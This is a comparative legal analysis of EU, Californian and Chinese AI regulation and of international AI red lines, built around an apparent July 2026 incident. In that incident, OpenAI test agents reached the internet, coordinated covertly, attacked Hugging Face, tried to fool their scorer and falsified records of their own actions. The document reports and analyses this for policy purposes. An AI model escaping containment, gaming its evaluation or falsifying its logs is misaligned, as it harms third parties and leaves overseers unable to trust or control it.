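荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article, describes the draft's thresholds. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if any one of three conditions held:

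- Training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The draft also tries to define agents by what they can do, using unusually concrete thresholds. It would restrict, for instance, planning technology that can break a task into 20 or more linked steps with stated levels of accuracy, and technology that lets at least 60 agents work together at once.

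The ranking condition adjusts as models improve, unlike a fixed number of operations. But a model could drop out of the top ten just because a competitor released a better one, and someone has to decide which ranking counts.

The export controls apply to transfers of technology out of China. Selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, or letting a foreign company take over its Chinese owner would count, as would installing a restricted model on a customer's servers in another country. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) that letting foreigners use the model through an API, an app or a website would not count. The same model can therefore fall under the rules for services when a Chinese company offers it to the public in China, and under export controls when the company sends it abroad.

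Technology already in the public domain is exempt, which matters greatly because Chinese developers publish the weights of so many models. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the global top ten and has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the threshold. The controls wouldn't restrict it because its weights are public. They would cover ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters and closed weights. Future open releases would get an automatic license, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

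The restrictions aren't final, but the registration requirement has applied since October 16. Companies must register covered exports with the commerce ministry beforehand, including exports they had begun but not finished by that date. The spokesperson's reasons for the controls included keeping AI under human control and protecting critical infrastructure from malicious code made by AI. The rule would do little about loss of control inside China, because a developer that trained a model with 10^27 operations and ran it only in Beijing would have nothing to register.

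### Whether a filing is a license for a model

Scholars have disagreed about whether the generative AI procedure amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who relied on lawyers' reports that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices and didn't need a license before launch. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators treated the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until satisfied with a model's safety and security.

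For full filings, most of the evidence favors Sheehan. Officials test the product before the public can use it and can make the company retrain the model. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that nobody really fails, since a company can always adjust its model and try again, but the company can't launch until it passes. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 percent had completed the process. Regulators hadn't necessarily rejected the rest, since research institutions had built 60 of them and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. Zhang's description fits the old algorithm filing better, and probably fits registration too.

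The penalties for operating without a filing also look somewhat like those of a licensing system, because a service can be suspended or removed from app stores. For a large platform, that is far more serious than the fine, which under the 2022 provisions is at most 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) for a company that refuses to correct a breach. CAC made missing filings a target of a campaign that began in April 2026. By July it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products for various breaches, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

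This is closer to a license for a company's service than a license for a model. A company needs no filing to train a model, study it or use it internally, and permission for one company to offer a model doesn't pass to another company that runs the same weights. The trigger is the service's possible influence on public opinion, which has little to do with whether the model can design a virus. In this respect, regulators treat a chatbot much as they treat a social network. A draft revision of China's general rules on internet services, published in July 2026, uses the same trigger for security assessments, as CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) shows.

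CAC is probably best described as licensing a company to offer a particular service after examining the model inside it. This makes the procedure easier to extend than seeing it only as service licensing or only as model review would suggest. CAC already has test accounts, technical standards and the power to delay a launch, so it could add tests for help with biological weapons or for autonomous hacking without a new statute. Bit Wise makes a similar point about future frontier risks.

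Such tests would still come too late for some of those risks. A Chinese developer would not have to make a generative AI filing for an internal research model like the one involved in OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, although computer crime law would apply and an ethics committee might review the work. It is unclear whether the rules cover a developer that publishes weights without offering a service. A company that later runs those weights for the Chinese public must file, but its filing does not cover people who run them privately or in another country.

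A national AI law could change this. In July 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, called for faster work on one. A model law from scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would set separate duties for foundation models and require licenses for high-risk AI activities. The model law has no legal force, but a similar national law could require developers to get permission before they have a service to file.

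## Two cases under all three laws

The three laws can treat the same facts very differently, as an invented case and a real one show. In the invented case, an American company trains a language model with 2×10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. A European firm fine-tunes the model with 10^24 FLOP and sells the result to employers as a tool for ranking job applicants. A Chinese company fine-tunes another copy, runs it on its own servers and offers it to the public as a chatbot. The real case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, most of which ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

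### The American developer

The American company used twice the compute that brings a developer under SB 53, so it became a frontier developer when the training run began. If it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million last year, it must publish a safety framework. SB 53 counts publishing weights as deployment, so the company must also publish a transparency report on release day, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. A company with less revenue would have to publish only the basic facts about the model.

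In the EU, the company is the provider of a model with systemic risk because the model was trained with 20 times the threshold amount of compute. The company must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt it from the ordinary documentation requirements, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

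Some of that paperwork is useful to the European firm. The European Commission expects the provider to describe the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, what a company needs in order to build on it, and the origin and selection of the training data. The provider has to offer this information without being asked.

China's generative AI rules apply to the American company only if it offers a service to the Chinese public. People in China can download the weights, but it is unclear whether publishing them counts as offering such a service.

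### The European recruitment firm

The European firm's 10^24 FLOP is 0.5 percent of the original compute. Under the one-third rule, it would normally have to use about 67 times as much to become the model's provider. If the American company kept its compute figure secret, the threshold for a model with systemic risk would instead be about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which is still more than the European firm used.

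Yet 10^24 FLOP is a lot of fine-tuning. If the model has 500 billion parameters, the 6 × P × D formula gives about 330 billion tokens of training data, as much text as 330 million CVs of 1,000 tokens each. A firm that used the same amount of compute to train a general language model from scratch would normally be that model's provider, because the usual threshold for a general-purpose model is only 10^23 FLOP. Starting from a far more capable model therefore leaves the recruitment firm with fewer duties for the model. The Commission can reply that the American company has already documented and assessed most of what is in the fine-tuned model.

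The ranking tool is a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Annex III list. The exemption for minor tasks isn't available, since ranking applicants involves profiling. The firm built the tool and sells it under its own name, so the firm is the provider, however much it fine-tuned the model. It doesn't need to become the provider through Article 25, because the American company released a model rather than a finished system.

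The firm's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2, 2027. If the tool is already on sale by then, sales to private employers stay exempt until its design changes significantly. Another large round of fine-tuning might be such a change. The employers will have the lighter duties of deployers. Discrimination and data protection law already apply to both the firm and the employers.

The firm would be much worse off if the American company had clearly excluded the EU market when it released the weights. The firm would then also be the provider of a model with systemic risk, and would have to evaluate the model even though it had done only half a percent of the training.

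California's SB 53 might also apply to the firm, but probably doesn't. If the law is read broadly, the fine-tuned model's total compute is 2.01×10^26 operations, which makes the firm a frontier developer. Under the narrow reading, which has better consequences, only the firm's own compute counts, and that is a hundredth of the threshold. A firm that did all its business in Europe would presumably also dispute California's power to regulate it. Selling a hiring tool doesn't by itself bring a firm under SB 53.

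### The Chinese chatbot company

The Chinese company's position is the clearest of the three. It offers a public chatbot built on weights that it has modified and runs itself, so it probably needs a full generative AI filing as well as the older algorithm filing. Officials will test the chatbot before the public can use it. The company's share of the training compute does not affect these requirements.

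The filing could be awkward because the company has to explain where the training data came from but knows only about the data it added. The best evidence for the rest may be the public summary of training content that the EU requires the American company to publish.

The EU rules don't apply to the chatbot if the company offers it only in China. The same question about fine-tuning arises under SB 53 as for the European firm, but this company's connection to California is even weaker.

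### Two faults in the original weights

Suppose the original training left the model with two faults. It marks down job applicants who have taken time off work, and it will help with a chemical weapon if the user words the request in a certain way. Both fine-tuned copies inherit both faults.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the recruitment firm must deal with the first fault, whoever caused it. A national authority can require the firm to correct the tool without first finding out what went wrong in the American company's training run. SB 53 doesn't address this fault, because unfair hiring isn't a catastrophic risk. The Chinese company must prevent discriminatory content, but the fault may not show up in a chatbot that never ranks applicants.

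The second fault is mainly the American company's responsibility under both SB 53 and the EU rules on systemic risk. The recruitment firm has little reason to test a hiring tool for knowledge of chemical weapons. The Chinese tests might catch the fault. If somebody discovers the fault after release, the American company can publish a corrected model but can't make the other two companies install it.

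### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, in an environment that it intended to isolate from the internet. By OpenAI's own account, agents reached the public internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and informed Hugging Face. It informed the public the next day.

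The nonprofit evaluator METR sent two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents treated a check on how they had reached their answers as a particular risk, but OpenAI had apparently never built that check.

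These figures are approximate. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. It didn't examine how OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the GPT-5.6 that OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of comparable scale that only a few employees used.

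On July 20, OpenAI stopped the evaluation. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked away the weights, though it found one more version still in use and shut that down on July 29. It also stopped training and running the research model and any models derived from it. OpenAI evidently wanted to contain the whole model family, since ending only the runs that had misbehaved would have left the same weights available for new ones.

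### SB 53 and the incident

SB 53 is the easiest of the three laws to apply to an unreleased model, because its main duties fall on the company that trained the model. OpenAI is a large frontier developer whatever it does with any particular model. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

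The definitions make this unsurprising, because nobody was hurt and the damage was apparently far below what the statute counts as a catastrophe.

The closest category is deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. METR found that agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, which may not count as evading monitoring, although anyone monitoring them would presumably have relied on the same records. The deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorized attack showed such a risk, but the state evidently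 disagreed.

The duties on internal use are broader because they don't depend on an injury, and testing a model inside the company probably counts as internal use. But the risk summaries that OpenAI must send the state, normally every three months, are a poor substitute for an incident report. They cover the company's own assessments, so they would contain little about a danger the company had overlooked, and the attack could have been over for weeks before the next summary was due. Even an incident report might not have become public, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law, according to the digest of the bill on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site.

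OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has now asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's November proposals include wider incident reporting and verified shutdown plans. The Governor also wants the power to cap "recursive self-improvement," in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would limit development, whether or not the successor ever reached a customer.

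### One attack, two answers in the EU

EU law might treat the two models in the attack differently. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6, and if it was on the EU market by July, the copies in the evaluation were the same model under the European Commission's lifecycle reading, even with their safeguards off. OpenAI's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk would then have covered them. The Commission lists a model's development, along with its sale and use, as a possible source of systemic risk, so a provider can't limit its assessment to what customers do.

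The answer for the research model depends on whether it came from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6. If it did, it was a version of a model already on the market. If it came from its own run, OpenAI could rely on the exemption for research before a model reaches the market. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, but that doesn't show whether they shared a run, because separate runs can be equally large. The AI Office could ask OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell from the models' behavior.

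The exemption has limits, because in the Commission's view internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A security test of an unreleased model doesn't look essential to any product. The attack did expose Hugging Face customers' data, some of which might have concerned Europeans. But the Commission probably has in mind a company that uses a model on people in its ordinary business, such as to screen its own job applicants, so it would be a stretch to treat a model's escape from a test as placing it on the market.

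The lifecycle reading could also matter for a related incident on July 19, when agents running on another internal model gained extensive access to OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as its next model, Astra, but was distinct because its later training differed. Under the lifecycle reading, that difference wouldn't matter if both came from the same pre-training run. Astra was not yet on sale, so the research exemption may have applied on July 19. But once a company releases one version of a model in Europe, it would have difficulty justifying a risk assessment that leaves out an incident with another version.

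Whichever reading is right, the Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its enforcement powers over these models began on August 2. The rules for high-risk systems would not have applied, because OpenAI was neither supplying the agents to anyone nor using them for a purpose on the high-risk lists.

### A Chinese laboratory in the same position

If a Chinese developer had run the same test, the generative AI measures would not have applied to the research model, because the public had no access to it. They probably wouldn't have applied to a test copy of a popular chatbot's model either, because a filing covers the service offered to the public, and a copy running in a laboratory isn't part of that service. The Chinese rules have no equivalent of the Commission's lifecycle reading, which connects the test copy to the public one through their shared training.

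That leaves the ethics review measures before the test and computer crime law after the break-in.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, mainly under laws much older than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its case, though neither claim requires one.

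In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 generally doesn't require companies to report a loss of control that injures nobody, so the law didn't ensure that the state would learn about the undisclosed incidents.

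These are allegations, though OpenAI's own report supports part of the case. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI found a serious compromise of its research systems on July 5, made some fixes, and resumed its security tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It also says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand how the agents were communicating, which could be read either as an excuse for the response or as part of what went wrong.

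OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. That other labs have the same problem is a fair point about who should face a lawsuit, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

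The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. The other remedies matter more, because the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public and give up any profits from its alleged violations, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. It is also simpler to determine whether the older laws apply. They cover how a company does business, so the court needn't calculate anyone's training compute or decide whether the research model was a version of GPT-5.6. But it will have to decide what precautions a reasonable AI developer should take, a decision SB 53 mostly leaves to the developer.

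### The three laws side by side

In the invented case, the three laws treat modification differently. The European firm had no duties for the model because its changes added only half a percent more compute, but a similar change would require a filing in China, and California's statute is ambiguous. Whether the recruitment tool was regulated depended only on its purpose. The EU was also alone in regulating both the model's developer and the tool's seller.

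The Hugging Face case showed that the laws treat internal use differently. SB 53 clearly applied to OpenAI, but its duties were too narrow to require a report of the attack. EU law sets broader duties for the kind of models involved, but it may not have applied to the one that did most of the damage.

| | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | China: public generative AI services |
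|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | General abilities, usually above 10^23 FLOP; more duties above 10^25 | A purpose or product on the high-risk lists | Training a foundation model with over 10^26 operations | Offering AI-generated content to the public; filing depends on possible influence on opinion |
| **Duty-bearer** | Provider of the model | Provider of the system; fewer duties for the deployer | Developer that trained the model; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Company offering the service |
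| **When duties start** | Mostly on entering the EU market; notice of systemic risk often before training | Before sale or first use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | When training starts; transparency report at release | Before public launch for a generative AI filing |
| **Effect of modification** | Another company normally becomes a provider above one third of the original compute | A substantial modification requires a new assessment and can change the provider | New report after a substantial modification; unclear for other companies that fine-tune | Another company offering a fine-tuned model probably needs its own filing |
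| **Internal use** | Research exemption before marketing, but probably not for versions of a model already on sale | Rules apply if a company uses its own system for a high-risk purpose | Large developers must manage the risk and send the state summaries | Outside these rules; ethics review may apply |
| **Open weights** | Less paperwork, except for models with systemic risk | No exemption | Publishing weights counts as deployment | Each company running the weights for the public needs a filing; unclear for the publisher |

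## What the three laws suggest for international red lines

The AI Act, SB 53 and the Chinese rules apply to companies that a regulator can inspect or a court can fine. Governments that want an international red line have to agree on its wording first, and then each has to implement it in its own country. The texts they could start from differ widely in what their bans apply to.

### What the international texts regulate

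The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes holding "all advanced AI providers" accountable to shared thresholds, which sounds like a rule for companies, but its examples are defined by what an AI system can do and whether it is developed, deployed or released. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, and another would prohibit developing and deploying systems that can replicate themselves without human authorization. A laboratory that built a dangerous hacking agent but did not release it would apparently comply with the first ban, while building a self-replicating agent could break the second even without release. The campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so the mismatch may only mean that drafting has barely begun.

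The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and other countries, produced a shorter list in Beijing. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This bans a capability, so a system could cross the line without attacking anyone. The red line on power-seeking instead covers actions. The statement puts the "onus" on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, and it calls on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. It therefore uses four units, mostly for different purposes.

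Later that year the scientists met in Venice and combined two of these units in one sentence. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks frontier developers to prove to their domestic regulators that no system they build or release would cross a red line. A third statement, from London in 2026, asks governments to coordinate against the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

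At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies voluntarily agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The promise covers models and systems before and after release, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others. It may base them on a model's capabilities, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to proceed without either breaking its promise.

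The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also works through companies. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The "Manchester Compact" that the British Prime Minister's Office proposed in November would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027, so nobody has yet had to define what must stay under human control. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 is much more specific, because it would limit the compute used in training runs. Inspectors would look for large computing sites and wouldn't have to judge how a model behaves.

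Only one treaty on AI is legally binding, and it avoids most of these choices. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lifecycle can include design, testing, sale and use, so the phrase could cover almost any unit a law might regulate. The duties fall on states. Each state must apply the convention to its own public authorities. For private companies, it must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures." The EU became the first Party in May 2026, and the convention had 21 signatures by September, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

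### One red line, drafted four ways

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), an article by a group of AI researchers and advocates, includes "No breaking into computer systems" among the possible red lines on AI behavior. It says a good red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and apply in the same way everywhere. A ban on unauthorized intrusion seems to meet all three criteria, but it may not once someone has to define what the ban applies to.

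Suppose a Canadian developer trains a model, and an Indian security company fine-tunes it to look for weak points in its clients' networks. A Brazilian bank runs the resulting agent on its own network and authorizes it to test only that network. One running copy finds a password that the bank uses to send staff lists to a payroll company in Portugal. The copy logs in to the payroll company's system and reads the salary records of forty other firms, which the password should not have given access to.

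| | Ban on weights | Ban on deployed systems | Ban on what instances do | Duty on responsible actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible wording** | Nobody may make or keep weights that can break into well-defended computers unaided | Nobody may supply or operate a system that breaks into computers without authorization | No running copy may enter a computer without its owner's authorization | Whoever develops or runs AI must take set precautions against unauthorized intrusion |
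| **Proof of a breach** | Tests of the model with its safeguards off | Tests of the product and its record in use | Logs that connect the intrusion to a particular copy | Company records, monitoring and response to alarms |
| **Who answers** | The developer and anyone else holding the weights | The supplier or the operator | Nobody, until a law names someone | The company that neglected its precautions |
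| **Effect of fine-tuning by another party** | Makes new weights, which need their own test | Whoever supplies the modified product answers for it | None on whether there was a breach | Each company answers for its own part |
| **Closest domestic rule** | EU duties on models with systemic risk, which manage dangerous capabilities without banning them | EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Computer crime law, which punishes people | SB 53's safety frameworks, if the state set their minimum content |

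A ban on weights is the only one of the four that can apply before anyone builds a product or starts an agent. But no test of the weights can separate authorized from unauthorized use. The agent used the same skill to test the bank's network, which was legal, as it used to enter the payroll company's server. The treaty would therefore have to ban the skill itself, including for people who defend networks.

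The Global Call tries to define the skill more narrowly. One of its examples is finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. But an unchanged model could cross that line if software companies became slower at issuing patches.

The results of capability tests also depend on the tools testers give the model. Suppose the treaty forbids weights that can break into more than 20 of 100 test networks. The Canadian model breaks into 12, so it is legal. The Indian company then writes better software around the model, lets each attempt run for longer, and breaks into 30 without changing the weights. Either the Canadian developer unknowingly had illegal weights from the start, or the limit applies to the whole system, including the software around the model. The treaty could require testers to use the best available tools, but those improve every few months, and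 the developer can't recall weights it has already published.

A ban on deployed systems avoids some of this, because a regulator can buy the security company's agent and test it as customers would use it. But the ban would not cover the Canadian developer unless that developer also sells a product. It also would not cover laboratories that have deployed nothing, which would exclude most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

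The ban on what instances do is closest to what most people would understand by the red line. The copy logged in to a computer without permission, which is a breach whatever anyone intended. Proving it takes evidence from two countries, since the payroll company's logs are in Portugal and the agent's are in Brazil. The draft's remedy is also small, because shutting down one copy leaves all the others with the same habit of trying passwords they find. The drafters would still have to decide whether a single intrusion is a breach, or only intrusions above some rate.

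A duty on responsible actors is easier to enforce, because a company can be located and keeps records, and it can apply before any intrusion. But suppose the bank had limited the agent's internet access, watched its activity and cut it off within two minutes. The bank might well have met its duty even though the agent had still read the salary records of forty firms. The Global Call defines red lines as bans on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances," and a duty to take precautions is weaker than that. The arguments over regulating companies that apply to SB 53 also apply to such a duty.

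The ban on instances and the duty on actors work better together, because the ban can define the forbidden event and the duty can specify what people must do to prevent it. The World Economic Forum recommends a similar combination of requirements before deployment, such as certification, and penalties after a breach.

### Who has to prevent the event

All three laws separate, to some extent, what triggers a duty from who bears it. Under SB 53, for example, a model's training compute triggers the law, and the duties fall on a company. A red line could likewise state what must not happen in one clause and who must prevent it in another. In the payroll case, the forbidden event would be the login. The security company could be responsible for the agent's safeguards and the bank for how it ran the agent. Nobody would have to decide whether "the AI" was the weights, the product or the running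 copy.

Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue for red lines that constrain both advanced AI and "related AI actors." This seems right, but a treaty that names the actors it binds imposes no duty on anyone else. A sentence in the Venice statement puts the burden on frontier developers. The bank is not a frontier developer, and the security company probably isn't either, so the two companies that could most easily have prevented the intrusion would have no duty under that sentence. SB 53 has a similar gap when two companies each do part of the training.

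Naming everyone doesn't solve the problem either. The World Economic Forum wants developers, deployers and end users to share accountability. If all three must prevent the same intrusion in the same way, the bank can say it trusted the security company, which can say it trusted the developer. China's deep synthesis rules handle this better by giving separate duties to the supplier of the technology and the company offering the service. Separate duties mean more paperwork, but a treaty could limit that by defining only a few roles, with one or two duties each.

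If the harm is a catastrophe, it matters little who pays compensation, but it still matters who is responsible for prevention, because somebody has to test the agent, restrict its access and respond to alarms at any hour. Of the lessons from the three laws, defining what triggers a rule separately from who must comply with it seems the safest to adopt. It adds one clause to a treaty and doesn't commit governments to any particular trigger.

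### When a modifier takes over

None of the three domestic laws gives negotiators a good rule for deciding when responsibility for a model passes to someone who modifies it. The EU uses a compute threshold, China appears to require a new filing for any change to the weights, and California's statute is unclear.

None of these fits a ban on intrusion. The Indian company's fine-tuning might use a millionth of the original compute and still turn a cautious assistant into one that hacks persistently, so the EU's one-third rule would not cover it. The Chinese approach would cover the company, but also someone who fine-tuned the same model to write wedding speeches.

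A better measure would be how often the model does what the red line forbids. Testers could put the model in a simulated company network, leave passwords to outside systems where it can find them, and count how often it uses them. If the original model does so in 2 of 1,000 runs and the fine-tuned version in 60, the fine-tuning has made the model about 30 times as likely to cross the line. The modifier should then be responsible for the version it made. The same rule could cover a company that changed only the model's instructions and tools, since those changes wouldn't show up in a measure based on weights or compute.

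A red line that takes effect at a tested capability threshold has drawbacks. Testing is a burden, and a hobbyist might not know that the test exists. A capable model might also behave well because it recognized the test. The scientists in Beijing anticipated this, since one of their red lines concerns systems that consistently mislead designers or regulators about how likely they are to cross the other lines. Negotiators would also have no domestic example to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found 127 prohibitions on AI uses, capabilities or outcomes, and none of them states a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

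A treaty could reduce the burden by presuming a modifier responsible in obvious cases, such as when it deliberately removes safeguards or trains the model on hacking. Other modifiers would need the test only if they sold an agent with access to outside networks. A compute threshold could still cover very large changes that these rules miss.

The phrase "takes over" is a bit dangerous, because if all responsibility passed to the modifier, a developer could publish weights with weak safeguards and leave the consequences to whoever removed them. It would be fairer to add the modifier's responsibility to the developer's, so that the developer still answers for changes it should have expected.

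### Bans that apply before release

Many duties under the AI Act start when a company places an AI system or model on the market, and China's generative AI rules apply to services for the public. These triggers suit laws about products and services, but they are a weak basis for a ban on intrusion, because an agent can reach other people's computers from inside a laboratory.

The international texts also split on this. The Seoul companies promised not to "develop or deploy," while the Global Call's example on cyberattacks concerns release. The Council of Europe's convention perhaps has the most useful wording. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A similar clause for intrusion might exempt research unless a test could affect the computers of someone who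 hasn't agreed to take part. A researcher could then let an agent attack a copy of a hospital network on an isolated machine, but the ban would apply if the machine could connect to the internet.

The convention can do this partly because it isn't a market law. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

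Developers have a decent argument against red lines that also cover development and internal use. They need to measure how well models can hack, often with safeguards off, and a ban on developing models that hack well could stop the research that shows how dangerous they are. Internal work is also much harder to check than products on sale. An inspector can buy a product in any country but needs permission to enter a laboratory, and few governments would readily let foreign inspectors see unreleased models. A treaty that covered internal use without any means of inspection would mostly bind countries with honest companies and an active press.

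These are reasons to choose the internal duties carefully. Duties to isolate tests, keep logs and report any escape to a national authority would cover the main danger without requiring a company to show its weights to a foreigner.

A wider exception would probably do more damage. The convention doesn't require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defense altogether. Intelligence agencies break into computers as part of their work. A red line on intrusion that exempted them would leave out some of the most capable attackers, but without the exemption, their governments might refuse to sign.

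### The EU split as a template

The AI Act's ban on sexual deepfakes judges suppliers by their system's design and safeguards, and users by their purpose. The same split would work quite well for many computer intrusions. If a gang tricked a well-protected AI agent into attacking a hospital, the gang would be in breach but the supplier would not. A supplier whose agent would attack any address a customer typed in would be in breach even before any attack took place.

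The consent rules also transfer to hacking agents. A provider of AI-generated nudes needs a reliable way to confirm that the person depicted has agreed. A provider of a hacking agent could similarly require proof that the customer controls the network. For instance, the customer might have to place a particular file on each server before the agent may access it. The agent in the payroll case would have found no such file in Portugal, and a technical block could have stopped it.

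But the payroll case also shows where the split fails. The bank never meant to enter the payroll company's server, so it had no forbidden purpose. The security company, as the supplier, wasn't in breach either if its safeguards were adequate and this was a rare failure. An AI would have crossed the red line without anyone breaking the rule. The EU accepts that result for an occasional accidental image, but it is harder to accept if an AI enters a power company's server.

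A treaty could fix this by borrowing from the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which require deployers to oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents, whatever the deployer's purpose. Under a similar duty, the bank would have to monitor its agent and promptly tell the payroll company about the intrusion. Treaty drafters should also avoid copying the word "deployer," because the EU definition leaves out personal use, and someone using an agent at home can also do a lot of harm.

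The split is therefore a good starting point for addressing misuse, where somebody wants the forbidden result. It needs the extra duty to cover loss of control, because nobody intends that outcome.

### What twenty middle powers have written

The three laws differ from what most other governments have done. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examines nineteen countries and the EU, which it classes as middle powers because they regulate or buy advanced AI but host no frontier developer. It covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that were in force or under discussion by July 30, 2026. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

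Duties to evaluate AI mostly attach to systems in a particular context. Forty-three provisions fall on deployers and forty on providers, and only the EU and Korea tie duties to a property of the model itself. Korea's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations would therefore trigger such duties in the EU but not in Korea.

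Most of the prohibitions, too, concern uses: 90 of the 127, compared with 24 that concern a capability and 13 an outcome. None concerns offensive cyber capability, although workshops held for the Global Call and The Future Society's Athens roundtable both included cyberattacks among the areas that need red lines. The study counted only rules directed at general-purpose AI, so it left out ordinary computer crime law, which may still prohibit hacking with AI in those countries. Still, negotiators would find hardly any AI-specific wording on cyberattacks to borrow.

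A treaty would also need a way to detect breaches, but more than half of the domestic prohibitions do not mention detection. Of the 39 absolute bans, which most resemble red lines, 27 include no way to detect a breach. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

The study covers twenty deliberately chosen jurisdictions, so these numbers don't represent the world. The count of provisions measures how much a government has written, not how strict it is. The study also excludes defense and national security, where some rules on cyberattacks may exist.

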